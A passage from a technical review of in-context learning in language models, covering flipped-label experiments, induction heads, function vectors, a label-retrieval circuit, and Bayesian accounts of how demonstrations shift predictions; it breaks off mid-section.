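Kossen and colleagues dispute the idea that small models ignore flipped labels. They tested LLaMA, LLaMA-2 and Falcon models with every number of demonstrations from zero to the most that would fit, and recorded probabilities as well as accuracy. On tasks that a model could do, random labels almost always lowered the probability it assigned to the right answer, even where its accuracy barely changed. When the labels were flipped, even smaller models came to predict the flipped labels more accurately than chance.

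However, the models remained less certain with flipped labels than with correct ones. Kossen and colleagues measured this with entropy, which is higher when a model spreads its probability more evenly over the labels. The difference in entropy levelled off instead of shrinking towards zero. On SST-2 it was almost three times as large for the 13-billion-weight LLaMA-2 model as for the 70-billion one, but on a news-topic dataset the 70-billion model had the larger difference. Telling the models about the flip in an instruction helped at first, but made no difference once the prompt contained enough demonstrations.

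Kossen and colleagues concluded that pre-training has a permanent effect that demonstrations cannot overcome. Their curves support this for the prompt lengths that 2023 models could handle, but applying it to prompts with thousands of demonstrations is an extrapolation.

They also found that models do not give equal weight to every demonstration. In one set of prompts, N correct demonstrations came before N flipped ones. In another the flipped ones came first, and in a third the two kinds alternated. All three contained the same amount of evidence for each rule, so a learner that treated all evidence equally would have made the same predictions on all three. But the models leaned towards whichever rule was demonstrated later. A wrong label is therefore likely to do more damage at the end of a prompt than at the beginning.

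State-space models also tend to follow flipped labels, though they have no attention heads and instead compress the text so far into a running summary of fixed size. *Understanding In-Context Learning Beyond Transformers* (Wang, Tse and Zhu, 2025) compared three transformers, two state-space models and two hybrids, all with 1 to 1.5 billion weights. When answers were scored against the flipped labels, all seven models did better with flipped demonstrations than with none, and the transformers benefited most from additional demonstrations.

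Even with this gain, most answers may not have followed the flipped labels. In a two-label task, a model that is right 80% of the time without demonstrations scores only 20% against flipped labels. If demonstrations raised that score to 40%, the model would have gained 20 points while still following its prior in most cases. The comparison does show that models of this size respond to a consistent wrong rule, which is evidence against a sharp threshold of scale.

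### Can small models flip their labels?

Krishna Kumar (2025), in *Semantic Anchors in In-Context Learning*, argues that they cannot. The paper tested eight open models of 1 to 12 billion weights on eight tasks, with up to 8 demonstrations. Its main measure is the "semantic override rate". If y* is the true label and φ(y*) the flipped one, this is

**override rate = P(prediction = y* and prediction = φ(y*))**

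The flip changes every label, so no prediction can match both the original label and the flipped one. A model would score zero whether it followed the flipped labels perfectly or ignored them. Krishna Kumar reports a rate of exactly zero in all 320 combinations of model, task and random seed, and treats this as the central finding, but the result follows from the definition of the rate and provides no evidence about the models.

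The accuracy figures are more informative. These are the percentages of answers on SST-2 that matched the true label when all the demonstrations were flipped:

| Model | None | 1 | 2 | 4 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, base | 90.5 | 78.5 | 83.4 | 66.4 | 37.4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, instruction-tuned | 90.4 | 86.6 | 76.4 | 68.6 | 47.4 |
| Gemma 3 1B | 48.9 | 84.0 | 79.2 | 73.5 | 66.9 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 94.1 | 87.0 | 87.9 | 84.8 | 81.6 |
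| Gemma 3 12B | 89.6 | 90.1 | 85.0 | 73.0 | 63.0 |

With 8 flipped demonstrations, the instruction-tuned Llama model gave the flipped label 52.6% of the time and the true label 47.4% of the time, so the demonstrations had cancelled its prior without replacing it. The base version followed the flipped labels in about 63% of its answers. Accuracy was still falling steeply between 4 and 8 demonstrations, so the experiment used too few demonstrations to show where it would settle. Wei and colleagues had used 32 for a two-label task.

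The results for the smallest Gemma model illustrate task recognition. The model did no better than guessing without demonstrations, but a single demonstration with the wrong label raised its accuracy to 84.0%, about the same as with 8 correctly labelled ones. The demonstration evidently let the model identify the task, and one wrong label was too little to change which reviews it classified as positive. Adding more demonstrations with flipped labels lowered its accuracy.

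Krishna Kumar's instructions also favoured the prior. Every prompt told the model to classify the sentiment of a review as "POS" or "NEG", so a model that gave the true label was following the instruction in its ordinary sense. The prompt contained two conflicting signals, and the experiment cannot separate the effect of the instruction from that of pre-training.

The argument is stronger for tasks with more than two labels. For news topics, Krishna Kumar replaced each of the four labels with the next one. With 8 demonstrations, the instruction-tuned Llama model gave the true label 43.9% of the time and the shifted label only 20.8%, so about a third of its answers matched neither. The demonstrations disrupted the model's usual behaviour without teaching it the new mapping. This is partly to be expected, because 8 demonstrations include only about two examples of each label.

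Krishna Kumar argues more broadly that correct demonstrations refine a model's prior rather than replace it. On SST-2, the instruction-tuned Llama model gave the same answer with 8 correct demonstrations as with none in 89.8% of cases. But on a dataset of paired questions, where the model judged whether the two meant the same thing, accuracy rose from 40.6% to 78.4% and only 34.9% of answers stayed the same, which is too large a change to call refinement.

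### When the demonstrations win

The stronger the model's prior for the original label, the further flipped demonstrations have to shift the margin to change the answer. If a model without demonstrations assigns "negative" nine times the probability of "positive" for the stale-bread review, the shift must exceed ln 9, or about 2.2 nats. If the model favours "negative" by only 55% to 45%, just over 0.2 nats is enough.

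The shift is larger when there are more demonstrations, all following the same rule, and when demonstrations are near the query. Larger models generally respond more strongly, but size is an unreliable guide, since the 1-billion-weight Gemma model followed flipped labels more often than the 4-billion one. Newer models that take images as well as text also benefit from demonstrations that contradict what they learned in training. *In-Context Learning Can Help Vision-Language Models Overcome Training Priors* (2026) tested such models, with 2 to 235 billion weights, and found improvements with up to 32 demonstrations. The labels were balanced wherever possible, so a preference for the most frequent answer is unlikely to explain the gain.

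The kind of task matters too. *Fine-Tuned In-Context Learners for Efficient Adaptation* (2025) tested a model on whether a series of steps leads back to the starting point, with "yes" and "no" swapped. The model did very badly with demonstrations alone and much better with fine-tuning, especially when the two were combined. Writing out the reasoning may also help a model apply an unfamiliar rule. *Rethinking the Chain-of-Thought* (2025) found that a model with 8 billion weights followed flipped labels in some tasks when it reasoned step by step before answering.

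Learning from demonstrations is most useful on tasks where a model's prior is weak or wrong, as with the private messages. Wrong demonstrations can also do the most harm on these tasks.

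## How attention heads turn demonstrations into a prediction

An attention head carries information from the demonstrations to the final arrow using vectors it computes from the residual streams. It computes a query vector (unrelated to the query in a prompt) at the current position, and a key and a value at each position it can read from. The more closely a position's key matches the query vector, the more of that position's value the head adds to the current residual stream.

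Researchers find out what a head does by interfering with it. Ablation switches the head off by replacing its output with zero or with its average output. In activation patching, a more selective method, the experimenter runs the model on two prompts, saves an internal vector from one run and inserts it at the same place in the other. *Causality ≠ Invariance* (Opiełka, Rosenbusch and Stevenson, 2026) gives the example of a prompt that pairs "hot" with "cold" and "big" with "small", and a corrupted version that replaces "hot" with "house" and "big" with "eagle". Both prompts end with "clean". If moving one head's output from the intact run into the corrupted run makes "dirty" more likely, that head carries information about the antonym task.

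### Induction heads

Take a sequence A B … A, such as a story that mentions "Odo Brankly" and later reaches "Odo" again, with each name as one token. Elhage and colleagues found that small transformers complete such sequences with two heads in different layers:

1. At B, a previous-token head reads the position just before it. It adds to B's residual stream the information that the preceding token was A.
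2. At the second A, a head in a later layer computes a query vector that matches keys carrying the information "comes after A". The best match is the position of B.
3. This later head, the induction head, copies B's identity to the current position, which makes B more likely as the next token.

The rule works for any A and B, including pairs that never occurred together in training. Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues (2025) point out in *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* that it needs two layers, because nothing links B to the second A until the previous-token head has copied information about the first A to B's position. They trained a simplified two-layer transformer to recall the label of an item from a list of item-label pairs. Under idealised assumptions, they proved that training could change the weights in only 19 independent ways, however large the model. Three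 of these were enough to form an induction head. One linked each label to the item before it, another linked the query to the label whose item it matched, and the third turned the retrieved label into the output. When they froze the other 16 at zero, the induction head still formed, and slightly sooner.

The claim that such heads drive in-context learning comes from *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022). The paper defines an induction head as one that, on a repeated sequence of random tokens, attends to the token that followed the current token's earlier occurrence and makes that token more likely. Literal copying would not solve the restaurant prompt. The last token is an arrow, and the earlier arrows precede "positive", "negative" and "positive", so a literal induction head would favour "positive" by two to one. Olsson and colleagues also proposed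 that similar circuits complete patterns when the earlier pair of tokens only resembles the current pair. A head that matched one complaint with another could give the right answer.

"In-context Learning and Induction Heads" studied 34 transformers over the course of training and ablated heads more than 50,000 times. In every model with more than one layer, induction heads formed during a short early period in which the model also gained most of its ability to use context. Changing the architecture so that the heads formed at a different time also changed when this gain occurred. In small models, removing the heads greatly reduced the use of context. The evidence for large models was mainly correlational, and the paper describes its case as preliminary and indirect.

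Olsson and colleagues also measured in-context learning in an unusual way. They compared a model's loss on the 500th token of a text with its loss on the 50th. Loss is the negative log-probability the model gives to the token that actually comes next, so lower is better. The difference measures how much a longer stretch of ordinary text helps the model's predictions, even if the text contains no demonstrations. They acknowledged that researchers more often use "in-context learning" to mean learning a specific task from examples, and expected the two to correlate on average.

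Later work supports the idea that induction heads can do more than literal copying. In *A Circuit for Predicting Hierarchical Structure In-Context in Large Language Models*, Saanum, Demircan and colleagues (2025) built sequences in which the same token had different successors in different contexts, as "San" does in a text that mentions both San Antonio and San Francisco. Some induction heads in later layers learned over the course of the sequence which successor to attend to, while others, mostly in earlier layers, attended to both. Ablating all the induction heads reduced the accuracy of two models, with 0.5 and 1.5 billion weights, to chance. But the sequences consisted entirely of repeated patterns, so induction heads had an obvious role in predicting them.

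### Function vectors

A different line of research began by testing whether a model condenses its demonstrations into a description of the task. Hendel, Geva and Globerson (2023), in *In-Context Learning Creates Task Vectors*, used prompts such as "Apple → Red, Lime → Green, Corn →", where the answer is "Yellow". They first replaced the query with an unrelated one, "Plum", and saved the residual stream at the final arrow after a middle layer. Then they ran the model on "Corn →" alone and replaced the arrow's vector at the same layer with the saved one. Although the second run contained no demonstrations and the saved vector contained no information about corn, this procedure kept about 80–90% of ordinary few-shot accuracy across 18 simple tasks. With no demonstrations and no inserted vector, the models reached only 10–20% accuracy.

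The inserted vector also usually overrode demonstrations of another task. Hendel and colleagues gave a model examples of turning verbs into the past tense, then inserted a vector for the "-ing" form, and the model produced the "-ing" form 95% of the time. In two similar conflicts, the model followed the inserted vector in 77% and 78% of cases. All the tasks had one-token answers, and the experiment did not show how the model forms the vector.

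Todd, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Function Vectors in Large Language Models*, traced such vectors to particular heads. They recorded each head's average output at the end of prompts that demonstrated a task correctly. Next they shuffled the labels among the demonstrations, so that the prompt no longer showed the task, and patched in one head's average output at a time:

**effect of a head = P(right answer | shuffled prompt, head's output replaced by its average) − P(right answer | shuffled prompt)**

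A few heads had a large effect on many tasks. In GPT-J, Todd and colleagues took the top 10 of 448 heads and summed their average outputs for a task. The sum is that task's function vector. To test it, they added it to the residual stream at the last token of a new prompt, about a third of the way through the layers. These are average accuracies over six tasks, such as giving antonyms, capital cities or French translations:

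| Model | Shuffled labels | With function vector | No demonstrations | With function vector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J (6 billion weights) | 39.1% | 90.8% | 5.5% | 57.5% |
| GPT-NeoX (20 billion) | 32.5% | 90.7% | 6.7% | 57.1% |
| Llama 2 (70 billion) | 52.3% | 96.5% | 8.2% | 83.8% |

Todd and colleagues used only queries that the model answered correctly with ten good demonstrations, so the percentages measure how much of the model's few-shot ability the vector restored. The vector had little effect when they inserted it in late layers, so it probably triggers a procedure that the remaining layers carry out, rather than containing the answer itself.

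Function vectors are less abstract than these results suggest. The antonym vector worked in ordinary sentences, raising GPT-J's rate of antonyms after 'The word "x", means' from 1.5% to 55.2%. But Opiełka and colleagues found that vectors for the same concept point in nearly unrelated directions when one comes from open-ended prompts and the other from multiple-choice prompts. When they inserted antonym vectors into a 70-billion-weight Llama model at the query "salty", the vector from open-ended English prompts raised the probability of "sweet" by 56 percentage points. The vector from multiple-choice prompts mostly raised the probability of an opening bracket, which starts an answer in that format. Effective function vectors also tend to appear only at the colon before an answer, according to *Just-in-time and distributed task representations in language models* (2025).

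Each demonstration makes a roughly separate contribution to the vector. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *How Few-Shot Examples Add Up*, extracted a vector vᵢ for demonstration i by letting the final position read only that demonstration and the query. The function vector of the whole prompt was then close to a weighted sum:

**v(prompt) ≈ w₁v₁ + w₂v₂ + … + wₙvₙ**

The average cosine similarity between the two sides was at least 0.925, where 1 means the same direction. In ordinary prompts, the heads generally attended more to later demonstrations. Other prompts included ambiguous demonstrations. For example, if the task is to capitalise words, "Rome → Rome" is ambiguous because it also fits copying. In these prompts, the heads attended more to demonstrations that fitted only one task, and this effect was stronger when information could pass from earlier demonstrations to later ones.

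### Which heads carry few-shot accuracy

By 2023, there were two candidate mechanisms. Yin and Steinhardt (2025), in *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, compared them in 12 models with 70 million to 7 billion weights. They used 26 tasks to identify function-vector heads and 19 others to measure accuracy with ten demonstrations.

The top 2% of heads by induction score and the top 2% by function-vector score were mostly different heads, and in seven models the two groups did not overlap. But the scores were correlated. A typical function-vector head ranked around the 90th to 95th percentile for induction, so removing many induction heads also removes some function-vector heads. Yin and Steinhardt controlled for this by sparing the top 2% of one kind whenever they ablated the other.

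With this control, ablating induction heads in models with more than a billion weights reduced few-shot accuracy only about as much as ablating random heads. Ablating function-vector heads still reduced it substantially, and the gap between the effects of ablating the two types widened with model size. Olsson and colleagues had instead measured the drop in loss along a text. In models with more than 345 million weights, that drop depended more on induction heads than on function-vector heads, although the difference shrank in larger models. Much of the earlier disagreement therefore came from using "in-context learning" to mean both few-shot accuracy and the drop in loss.

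The comparison somewhat favours function-vector heads, because Yin and Steinhardt selected them by their effect on few-shot answers and then measured few-shot answers. Using separate tasks for selection and measurement reduces this bias but doesn't eliminate it. The bias does not as easily explain the small effect of the remaining induction heads, because the selection method didn't require that effect to be small.

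Induction heads may still matter for how in-context learning develops. In the Pythia models, they appeared at about training step 1,000 of 143,000, while function-vector heads appeared at about step 16,000. Many function-vector heads began with high induction scores that later declined, and no head changed in the opposite direction. Yin and Steinhardt suggest that the simpler induction mechanism helps a model learn the more complex function-vector mechanism.

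How much a model relies on each type of head also depends on how it acquires its depth. *How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models* (Kapl, Maile and colleagues, 2026) compared an ordinary 3-billion-parameter model with one that grew during training by duplicating layers and one that applied some of its layers twice. Function-vector heads remained important in the grown and looped models, but removing induction heads reduced few-shot performance more in these two than in the ordinary model.

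### From labelled sentences to an answer

Function vectors suit tasks such as giving antonyms, where one description covers every query. A prompt with made-up labels also requires the model to retrieve the label that goes with the query's class. Gao and Gao (2026), in *A Circuit for In-Context Learning*, followed this process from the demonstrations to the answer in three base models with 3 to 4 billion weights: Qwen3-4B, SmolLM3-3B and Llama-3.2-3B. Their prompts contained short sentences in two classes, such as good and bad experiences or animals and food. The restaurant reviews can take the same form:

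```
The dumplings were worth the queue. → foo
Our soup arrived cold, twice. → bar
Friendly staff and a superb fish curry. → foo
The waiter lost our order. → bar
We waited an hour for stale bread. →
```

In Qwen3-4B, the model reaches "bar" in roughly these steps:

1. **Writing.** About twenty writer heads in the middle layers read each sentence from the position of its label. They add the sentence's class to the label's residual stream. The position of the first "foo" now holds both the label's identity and the information that it followed a favourable review.
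2. **Classifying the query.** At the final arrow, two heads add a representation of the new sentence's class, here a complaint.
3. **Reading.** About ninety reader heads in the upper layers match that class against the classes stored at the label positions. They attend mostly to the two positions that followed complaints and copy their label, "bar".
4. **Gating.** Sixteen heads in the early layers detect whether any label has occurred before. Their signal reaches the final arrow and lets the readers attend to the labels. If no label repeats, the readers attend mainly to the first token of the prompt, which gives them little information about the answer.
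5. **Braking.** About two dozen brake heads lower the probability of the most recent label. Here that happens to be the right one, so they work against the answer.
6. **Output.** Heads and feed-forward parts in the last layers turn what the readers have collected into the probabilities of "foo" and "bar".

The reader heads resemble induction heads, except that they match sentences of the same class instead of identical tokens. This is close to the looser pattern completion that Olsson and colleagues proposed. It is also compatible with Yin and Steinhardt's results, because their induction score measures only literal repetition, so a head that matches classes could be very important and still score low.

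The gate works because a head's attention weights must add up to one, so attention that does not go to the labels has to go elsewhere. Gao and Gao express a reader's attention to the matching labels as

**m = nₘeᴸ / (nₘeᴸ + (N − nₘ) + r + eˢ)**

Here N is the number of labels in the prompt, and nₘ is the number of matching labels, those that follow sentences of the query's class. L is the match score of the matching labels, with non-matching labels at zero, s is the score of the first token, and r stands for everything else. If N = 4, nₘ = 2, L = 2, r = 1 and s = 3, the reader gives 39% of its attention to the matching labels. If the gate lowers s by 3.25, that share rises to 80%. In three strong readers, Gao and Gao measured falls in s of 1.75 to 3.65 nats relative to the score of the matching labels.

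The formula fitted 127 of 140 Qwen heads to within 0.1 on prompts with twelve demonstrations, and predicted attention fairly well on prompts with one label per class. With eighteen demonstrations, it overestimated attention for more than 90% of heads. Each head seems to give matching labels a nearly fixed total amount of attention, so each label gets less when there are more of them. Gao and Gao cannot yet explain why.

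### The patching evidence

Most of the evidence comes from pairs of prompts that are identical except in one place. When Gao and Gao swapped "foo" and "bar" throughout a prompt, Qwen's margin changed by −7.18 nats. Patching the keys and values at the label positions in every layer reproduced this change exactly, but Gao and Gao prove that this would happen in any transformer, even an untrained one. A more informative test patched only the values, and only in the layers that contain the readers. This still accounted for 86% of the change, so the readers get the label's identity through the values.

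Replacing a demonstration's sentence with one from the other class, while keeping its label, affected the keys instead. In the eight most selective readers, patching the keys changed the margin by −0.55 nats, and patching the values changed it by +0.10. Both changes occur at the same label position, which supports the idea that this position stores a class to match and a label to copy.

The main interventions in Qwen had much larger effects than their controls:

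| Intervention | Change in margin (nats) | Control |
|---|---|---|
| Replace one demonstration's sentence with one of the other class | −2.87 | +0.08 with another sentence of the same class |
| Patch the two query-class heads from a run with an opposite query | −0.53 | Less than 0.05 either way with random pairs of heads |
| Ablate 20 readers | −0.74 | +0.02 with 20 random heads |
| Ablate 24 brakes | +1.39 | +0.22 with 24 random heads |

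No single head was essential. Removing any one head had an effect of at most 0.14 nats, and no head contributed more than 0.2 nats directly to the answer, so many heads must contribute to a margin of more than a nat. In a 1-billion-parameter Pythia model, Liu likewise traced most of the effect of a one-sided set of labels to four heads, none of which was indispensable.

Gao and Gao also replaced the output of every head at the final position except the ones they had identified. Keeping 79 heads preserved about 60% of the margin. After they screened for further heads and added 110, the set did better than the complete model, probably because many of the heads left out were brakes. This final set contains about a sixth of the model's 1,152 heads. Random sets of the same size did far worse. Because the test left every earlier position untouched, it is good evidence about how the model reads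 the labels but no evidence about how the class gets to them. The evidence for that comes from the patching experiments.

The evidence is weaker for the gate than for the readers. The idea of a gate came from Qwen's accuracy, which rose from about 20% with one demonstration per class to 60–80% with two and 96% with six. After Gao and Gao ablated the repeat-detecting heads, adding the gate's signal to prompts without repeated labels raised the margin by 0.58 nats. But blocking the signal from 20 readers only reduced this gain to 0.43 nats, so much of its effect may take another route. The gate was also much weaker in Llama-3.2-3B, which gave a label in 67% of prompts without repeated labels, compared with 10% for Qwen.

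An experiment with small transformers suggests that the gate develops when copying a label is only sometimes right. Gao and Gao trained the models from scratch on a similar task. No gate appeared when copying a matching label was always right, but one appeared in all four models that learned a version in which copying helped only when labels repeated. Training on ordinary text may have a similar effect, since most arrows and colons in it don't follow a list of demonstrations.

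In *Function-Vector Heads Are Two Populations*, Wang (2026) found a parallel to the brakes in three Pythia models tested on rules about pairs of numbers. Some task-sensitive heads supported the right label, and others, which Wang calls cancellers, suppressed it. Removing the cancellers raised accuracy by 2.4 to 6.8 percentage points in all six combinations of model and task, though the models were not good at these tasks. In the combination with the largest gain, accuracy rose from 54.6% to 61.4%, compared with 50% for guessing. In that same case, removing the supporting heads changed the margin for the right label by −0.25 nats, and removing the cancellers changed it by +0.29. Removing both had almost no average effect, so an experimenter who ablated them as one group would have wrongly concluded that neither mattered.

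### Order and model size

Reordering twelve demonstrations left Qwen's average margin unchanged but moved the margin by more than a nat in half of the prompts. The readers' match score is 0.5 to 0.85 nats higher for the last label than for the first, and the brakes offset this bias toward recent labels. When Gao and Gao removed the brakes, the model tended to predict whichever label came last. They expected training on long prompts to strengthen the brakes, but a brief fine-tuning run left them unchanged and made the model more dependent on its readers.

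To compare model sizes, Gao and Gao tested four Qwen3 base models with twelve demonstrations and meaningful labels such as "animal" and "food". They also tested a version of each prompt with the two labels swapped. They measured the margin in favor of the label that the demonstrations called for, so a positive margin on swapped labels means that the demonstrations outweighed the words' meaning. Half the sum of the two margins is the part that follows the demonstrations, and half the difference is the part that follows the words' meaning.

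| Model size (weights) | Ordinary labels | Flipped labels | Part from demonstrations | Part from meaning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 2.18 | −0.03 | 1.07 | 1.10 |
| 1.7 billion | 3.30 | +0.14 | 1.72 | 1.58 |
| 4 billion | 5.40 | +0.35 | 2.87 | 2.52 |
| 8 billion | 6.74 | +1.05 | 3.90 | 2.85 |

All figures are in nats. Both parts grow with model size, but the part from demonstrations grows faster, so the flipped-label margin rises from −0.03 to +1.05. Readers, brakes and a working gate were present at every size. A gradual change in the balance between two influences that small models also have can therefore explain why large models follow flipped labels more readily, without requiring a new mechanism.

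The total effect of the brakes on word meaning also rose with each increase in model size, from 1.7 to 4.0 nats. This is only a correlation across four models from one family, and many other things grow with size. In the instruction-tuned version of the 4-billion-weight model, demonstrations contributed 7.30 nats and meaning contributed 6.75. Both were about two and a half times their values in the base model, so their balance had hardly changed.

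### How far the circuit extends

Gao and Gao's account mainly covers two-class labelling with short sentences, one-token labels and up to twelve demonstrations. Their largest model had 8 billion weights, and they did not study long answers or instructions. Current frontier models are much larger, and most reason before answering, so they have many more steps in which to use a demonstration.

Even small models may differ in where they store the information. The older Llama model that Bai and colleagues tested relied heavily on the template even when it could attend to every label. If the label positions had held all the information it needed, hiding the template should not have hurt its performance much. The newer Gemma model they tested fits Gao and Gao's account more closely.

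The circuit is also limited to retrieving by features the model already represents. Qwen never learned to sort by the third letter of a word or by whether a count was odd or even, however many demonstrations it saw. When Gao and Gao wrote the missing class information into the label positions, accuracy rose from 50% to 71%. They found no step that resembled fitting a new rule. For this kind of task, the model seems to learn from demonstrations by attaching new labels to distinctions it can already make.

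### What the mechanism would predict about robustness

The following predictions are inferences from these mechanisms, not results of the experiments above.

Assigning labels to the demonstrations at random should reduce accuracy only slightly when the labels are familiar words. If the two parts of the margin add, random labels would cancel the part from demonstrations on average and leave the part from the labels' meaning. For the 4-billion-weight Qwen model, the part from meaning is about 2.5 nats, or odds of 12 to 1 in favour of the right answer. Made-up labels have no prior meaning, so assigning them at random should reduce accuracy to chance. The same model could therefore look robust or fragile depending on which words serve as labels.

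The harm from a single wrong label should depend on how many demonstrations share the query's class. If readers weigh matching labels equally, one wrong label among six is outweighed five to one, but one among two produces a tie. A mislabelled compliment should affect the prediction for a complaint much less, because the readers give it little weight. The gate doesn't reduce the harm, since it responds to repeated labels whether or not they are correct. *Understanding the Dynamics of Demonstration Conflict in In-Context Learning* examines heads that respond to corrupted examples more directly.

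The order of the demonstrations should affect individual answers more than average accuracy. Reader heads raise the scores of recent labels, while brake heads lower the score of the latest one. These effects can cancel out on average over many prompts even if they don't cancel out in any single prompt. Models with weaker brake heads should be biased towards the last label.

A change in the type of text should hurt the model's predictions when it changes how the model represents the classes. If a review in Shakespearean English matches the stored classes only weakly, the reader heads will attend more to the first token, and the model will rely more on its prior. Function vectors include details of format, so they should also help less when a query is laid out differently from the demonstrations.

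The effect of accidental patterns is harder to predict. Nothing in the lookup checks whether the stored distinction is the one the prompt's author intended. If every favourable review mentions dessert, a model that represents both sentiment and dessert could match on either, and more demonstrations with the same coincidence would not help separate the two.

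## Demonstrations as evidence: Bayesian and gradient-descent accounts

Research on attention heads shows which parts of a network carry information from the demonstrations to the answer. Two theories describe this process more abstractly by comparing it to known methods of learning from data. In the Bayesian account, demonstrations are evidence about which task the prompt sets. In the gradient-descent account, the network's layers fit a small model to the demonstrations. Statisticians know how both methods respond to bad data, so each theory leads to predictions about robustness.

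### Inferring a hidden task

Xie, Liang and colleagues (2021), in *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference*, start from the documents a model sees in pre-training, most of which keep to one kind of content. A short biography, for example, tends to give a name, then a nationality, then an occupation. A model can predict the next word better if it works out what kind of document it is reading. Xie and colleagues call this hidden variable a concept. Demonstrations that pair famous people with their nationalities are evidence for the biography concept, so the model continues "Marie Curie was" with "Polish".

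The prediction is an average over all concepts θ, weighted by how probable each one is given the prompt:

**P(answer | prompt) = Σ over θ of P(answer | θ, prompt) · P(θ | prompt)**

By Bayes' theorem, P(θ | prompt) is proportional to P(prompt | θ) · P(θ), so a concept θ gets more weight if it was common in pre-training and makes the demonstrations likely. Suppose that, given the restaurant prompt, a model assigns a probability of 0.8 to the sentiment task and 0.2 to tasks that favour neither label. If the sentiment task gives "negative" a probability of 0.95 for the stale bread, the model predicts "negative" with probability 0.8 × 0.95 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.86.

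One difficulty is that prompts don't look like pre-training documents. A prompt may put "Mahatma Gandhi" right after "German", which a biography rarely does. Xie and colleagues prove that inference can still succeed in a simplified setting, where each concept is a hidden Markov model (a process that moves between hidden states and emits a token from each). The weight of a wrong concept relative to the right one changes roughly as exp(n·r), where n is the number of demonstrations and r is the average log-likelihood ratio per demonstration. If r is −0.5, the relative weight falls to 0.7% of its starting value after ten demonstrations. The ratio r is negative only if each demonstration provides more evidence against the wrong concept than the unnatural jumps between demonstrations can obscure.

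That evidence comes from every token of a demonstration, including its input, which would explain why random labels did little harm in Min and colleagues' tests. The proof also assumes that the prompt's concept was among those in pre-training, so the account is mainly a theory of task recognition. It covers a new input-label mapping only if pre-training produced a concept general enough to include that mapping.

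Xie and colleagues also trained small networks on synthetic documents with this structure. Accuracy rose with the number and length of the demonstrations and depended on their order. Larger networks learned better from prompts than smaller ones, even with the same pre-training loss. The theory does not explain this, because it assumes a model that has fitted the pre-training data perfectly.

### What an ideal learner does with one wrong example

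Suppose a learner considers only two rules for the restaurant reviews, the ordinary one and the flipped one. It knows that 10% of labels are mistakes and initially considers the two rules equally likely.

A correctly labelled review has probability 0.9 under the ordinary rule and 0.1 under the flipped one, so it adds ln 9, or about 2.2 nats, to the log odds of the ordinary rule. A wrongly labelled review subtracts the same amount. After seven right examples and one wrong one, the ordinary rule leads by

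**(7 − 1) × ln 9 ≈ 13.2 nats**

which is odds of about 531,000 to 1. Even a learner that began by favouring the flipped rule 1,000 to 1 would now favour the ordinary one by more than 500 to 1.

Compared with eight right examples, the wrong one reduces the evidence for the correct task by 4.4 nats but has almost no effect on the answer. The learner still gives the right label a probability of about 90%, because it assumes that one label in ten is wrong. Random labels would leave the learner with its prior, so it would tolerate them on a task the prior already favors. It would tolerate a single wrong label on almost any task. Experiments show that real models can be much less tolerant of a single corrupted demonstration.

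The conclusion depends on whether the learner knows the error rate. If it has to estimate the rate, a wrong label also makes it less confident. A learner that starts with no view about how often labels follow the ordinary rule would estimate that they do so 9 times in 10 after eight right examples, but 8 times in 10 after seven right and one wrong. Its margin on the next query would fall from 2.2 to 1.4 nats.

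A learner that considers more rules may also find a pattern in the mistake. If the mislabelled review is about soup, the rule "ordinary labels, except that soup reviews are reversed" fits all eight examples and gains 2.2 nats on the ordinary rule. If the learner initially considered this rule 100 times less likely than the ordinary one, the ordinary rule still leads by 2.4 nats, but a second mislabelled soup review would nearly close the gap. It can therefore be rational to follow a wrong example on very similar queries.

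### Belief curves in real models

The ideal learner adds the same amount of evidence for every demonstration that fits a rule. Real models seem to add less and less. Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2026), in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, describe a model's belief in a target concept after N demonstrations as

**belief = σ(b + c·N^(1−a))**

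Here σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) is the sigmoid function, which turns log odds into a probability. The log odds before any demonstrations are b, the strength of the evidence is c, and a sets how quickly extra demonstrations lose value. With a = 0, every demonstration would count equally. With the invented values b = −4, c = 1 and a = 0.5, the formula gives:

| Demonstrations | Log odds | Belief |
|---|---|---|
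| 0 | −4 | 2% |
| 4 | −2 | 12% |
| 16 | 0 | 50% |
| 36 | 2 | 88% |
| 64 | 4 | 98% |

The first demonstration adds 1 nat to the log odds, while the thirty-seventh adds only 0.08. Belief still changes quickly near 50%, where probability is most sensitive to log odds. The two concepts are equally likely at N* = (−b/c)^(1/(1−a)), which is 16 here. If b were −3, N* would be 9, so a small difference in the prior can determine whether a prompt of a given length changes the model's behaviour.

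Bigelow and colleagues tested the formula mainly on an instruction-tuned Llama model with 8 billion weights. Each prompt contained up to 128 demonstrations, which were yes-or-no answers that fitted a persona, such as a narcissist. They also steered the model by adding a vector to its activations, which shifts b in the formula. Across five datasets, predicted and observed probabilities had an average correlation of 0.98 on held-out data, and the correlation for the crossover points was 0.97. The formula also worked for a task that swapped the labels "positive", "neutral" and "negative".

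The formula describes the average curve well, but its fit is weaker evidence that the model performs Bayesian inference. The held-out data came from other steering strengths on the same datasets, so predicting them was mostly interpolation within a smooth pattern. The formula also has several adjustable parameters, and many processes produce S-shaped curves. Bigelow and colleagues took the discount a from earlier observations of how predictions improve with context, rather than deriving it from Bayes' theorem. They also note that the formula fits averages better than individual responses. Every demonstration supported the target concept, so the fit does not show how the model's belief would change after a contradictory one.

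Kowalyshyn, Duggan and colleagues (2026), in *Belief or Circuitry?*, tried to separate such inference from simple copying. They prompted the base version of the same Llama model with sequences of words that followed random walks on two hidden networks, a grid and a ring. When the prompt mixed the two equally, the model's activations represented both layouts in separate directions. Adding a "grid minus ring" vector, computed from other prompts, moved the model's predictions towards the grid by 45% of the full difference between the two kinds of prompt. The vector was much less effective for particular connections that the prompt had not shown. They conclude that inference about structure operates alongside copying by induction heads.

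### A test of Bayesian consistency

A learner that treats examples as interchangeable must make the same prediction whatever their order, and the models that Kossen and colleagues tested already failed this requirement. Falck, Wang and Holmes (2024), in *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?*, tested a related requirement, the martingale property:

**P(Zₙ₊₁ = z | Z₁, …, Zₙ) = P(Zₙ₊ₖ = z | Z₁, …, Zₙ)**

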